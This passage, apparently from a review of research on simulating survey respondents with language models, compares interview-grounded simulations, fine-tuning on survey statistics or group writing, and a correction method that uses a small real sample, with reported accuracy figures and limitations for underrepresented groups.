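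Every model improved when the prompt contained all of a simulated person's earlier answers, and two of the twelve combinations of model and survey then did significantly better than independent draws. Larger models and more reasoning also helped in some cases, but no model matched the copula in any setting. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test fine-tuned models or prompts with long life stories, which are among the most promising ways to improve silicon samples.

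### Interviews with real individuals

A simulation can start from what a particular person has said instead of from a demographic label. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the questions and games two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations.

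The table shows how often simulations matched participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. The researchers removed the tested questions, and others that overlapped with them, from the information given to the model.

| What the prediction was based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic characteristics | 60.4% |
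| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic characteristics to predict people's answers was barely better than always guessing the most common answer. In a separate check on 200 participants, the simulation based on demographics agreed with the actual person 61% of the time, but it agreed 75% of the time with a simulation given no information about the person. It was mostly giving the model's default answers. The simulation based on the person's interview and survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time.

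The richer information also improved the sample as a whole. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure. The average absolute correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the human value of 0.12. In the five experiments, the demographic simulation exaggerated the typical effect about eightfold, and the richer one still did so about fivefold.

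Interviews did not help the simulations predict what people did in the games, which tested trust, generosity and cooperation. None of the simulations was more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Their choices were too close to the ones that earned the most money, which fits other evidence that models behave more rationally than people. People's accounts of their lives may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

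Park and colleagues also found that a random fifth of the interview transcript gave 67.1% accuracy, so shorter interviews might be enough. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that price, simulation makes sense only if researchers plan to ask the simulated people many more questions. All the participants spoke English and had agreed to a long conversation with a machine, and people who would refuse might be harder to simulate.

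### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from many people's answers instead of relying on one person's prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, on data from some participants and tested it on others. When given each person's interview and survey answers, the model reached 75.2% accuracy, up from 69.0% without fine-tuning. When given only demographic characteristics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so fine-tuning did not make up for having little information about each person. Fine-tuning also required other participants' answers to the questions being predicted, so it could not have replaced the first survey to ask them.

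A model can be trained on published statistics instead of individual records. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million sets of percentages from about 40 European countries, each set showing how one group answered one question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group, such as women over 65, will differ from it. The table covers 278 questions the model had not trained on, nearly all from familiar surveys. It shows the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the published figures.

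| Method | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|
| Assume each group matches the country | 5.6% |
| Add the group's usual difference | 5.1% |
| Imam's fine-tuned model | 4.5% |

Most of the accuracy came from the national result, which required surveying people. The fine-tuned model improved on a simple statistical adjustment by about half a percentage point. It was also better at predicting whether a group would be above or below the national figure. In a separate test, it got 84% of the clear differences right, compared with 77% for the statistical method.

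The gains did not extend reliably to new material. In a comparison on questions whose wording Imam's model had not been trained on, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than the model when given the same national results. On a public transport operator's survey, an earlier version of the model produced estimates that were less accurate than the reference figures it started from. Imam therefore proposes using some human answers from each unfamiliar survey to decide whether to apply the model's adjustments. Imam's company sells a product based on the model and has not released the model or its data, so other researchers cannot reproduce the results exactly.

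### Fine-tuning on a group's own writing

Developers can also train a model on what members of a group have written, without a survey. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested OpinionGPT, which uses a separate addition to a small language model for each group. Its developers trained each addition on answers from a Reddit forum where people ask that group questions, such as AskAGerman. The researchers compared OpinionGPT with persona prompts for ten groups, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

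For eight of the ten groups, the fine-tuned versions matched the real spread of answers more closely than persona prompts did. Persona prompts made the answers less varied than the unmodified model's, often because the model kept giving one stereotypical reply. Fine-tuning made them more varied, sometimes more than those of real people. This suggests that a group's own words contain information that the model does not produce when given only the group's label.

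The fine-tuned versions did worse on correlations. Williams and colleagues calculated how closely answers to pairs of questions rose and fell together across the ten groups, and compared the pattern with the human one. Persona prompts scored 0.16 and fine-tuning scored 0.09, while two halves of the human data, compared with each other, scored 0.999. The researchers suggest that training a separate version for each group may let the versions diverge.

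Even a good score on this test would not have shown that the simulated individuals were realistic, because the test uses each group's average answers. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged. In their data, independent draws scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, almost the same as real people, despite covering whole respondents poorly. The models' low scores still show that they failed to reproduce even the pattern of differences between groups.

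OpinionGPT represented old people and people from the Middle East less well than other groups. Williams and colleagues suspect that Reddit contains too little writing by these two groups. On the forum for old people, anyone born in or before 1980 counted as old, so its contributors may have been fairly young.

### Correcting many simulated answers with a few real ones

Researchers can also measure a model's errors on a small human sample and subtract them. They have the model answer for *N* simulated people who match the population, and separately for *n* real people whose answers they know:

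estimate = average of the *N* simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the *n* real people

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people say yes. For 400 real people, the model predicts that 60% will say yes, but only 40% do. The prediction is 20 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 20, or 42%. This estimate is right on average however biased the model is, provided that the 400 are a random sample of the population and the researchers have not adjusted the model to fit them.

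The 400 people would give an unbiased estimate on their own, so the simulated answers can improve only its precision. If *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's real answers, and *N* is very large, the best version of this method multiplies the variance of the human estimate by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, 400 interviews combined with simulated answers are about as precise as 784 interviews alone. With a correlation of 0.3, they are about as precise as 440.

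The benefit therefore depends on how well the model predicts individual answers, and demographic prompts predict them poorly. Interviews improve those predictions, but researchers would also have to interview each of the *N* simulated people, which would eliminate the saving. Ku and colleagues nevertheless consider combining human and simulated answers the most promising near-term use of silicon samples. The correction at least limits the harm a poor model can do, because the best version gives little weight to predictions that turn out to be useless.

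### People missing from the human data

Silicon sampling would be most useful for small groups, because an ordinary poll reaches so few of their members, but it also seems to do worst on them. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by the survey company Verasight in which simulated answers missed the real figures for the main demographic groups by about 8 points on average. The error was as large as 15 points for Black respondents on one question and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from such results. Part of the 30-point error may be chance, since Pacific Islanders are well under 1% of Americans and a typical poll includes only a handful of them. Verasight later compared 2,000 adults with a matched simulated sample, and Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that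 the simulation failed on non-political questions too.

All these ways of making simulated respondents more accurate need information from the people being simulated. Interviewers have to find those people, and fine-tuning on published statistics requires a survey that reached them and reported their answers separately. Fine-tuning on a group's writing requires that its members write, and those who do may be an unusual minority. Correcting a model's errors with a random sample of 400 people gives a sound estimate for the whole population, but a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute only about four people. If the model's errors for those people had a standard deviation of 0.5, the group's own correction would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 50 percentage points. A group missing from the sample would have no correction of its own.

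A model might still learn enough from the people it has data on to predict others. Researchers could test this by removing a group from the human data, such as everyone over 75, and comparing the simulation with that group's real answers. Park and colleagues held out individual participants, and Imam held out questions and later surveys, so neither study tested a model on an entire group missing from its training. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence about groups that surveys rarely reach, but they would not be conclusive, because people over 75 who answer surveys may have more in common with other respondents than with people who never answer them.
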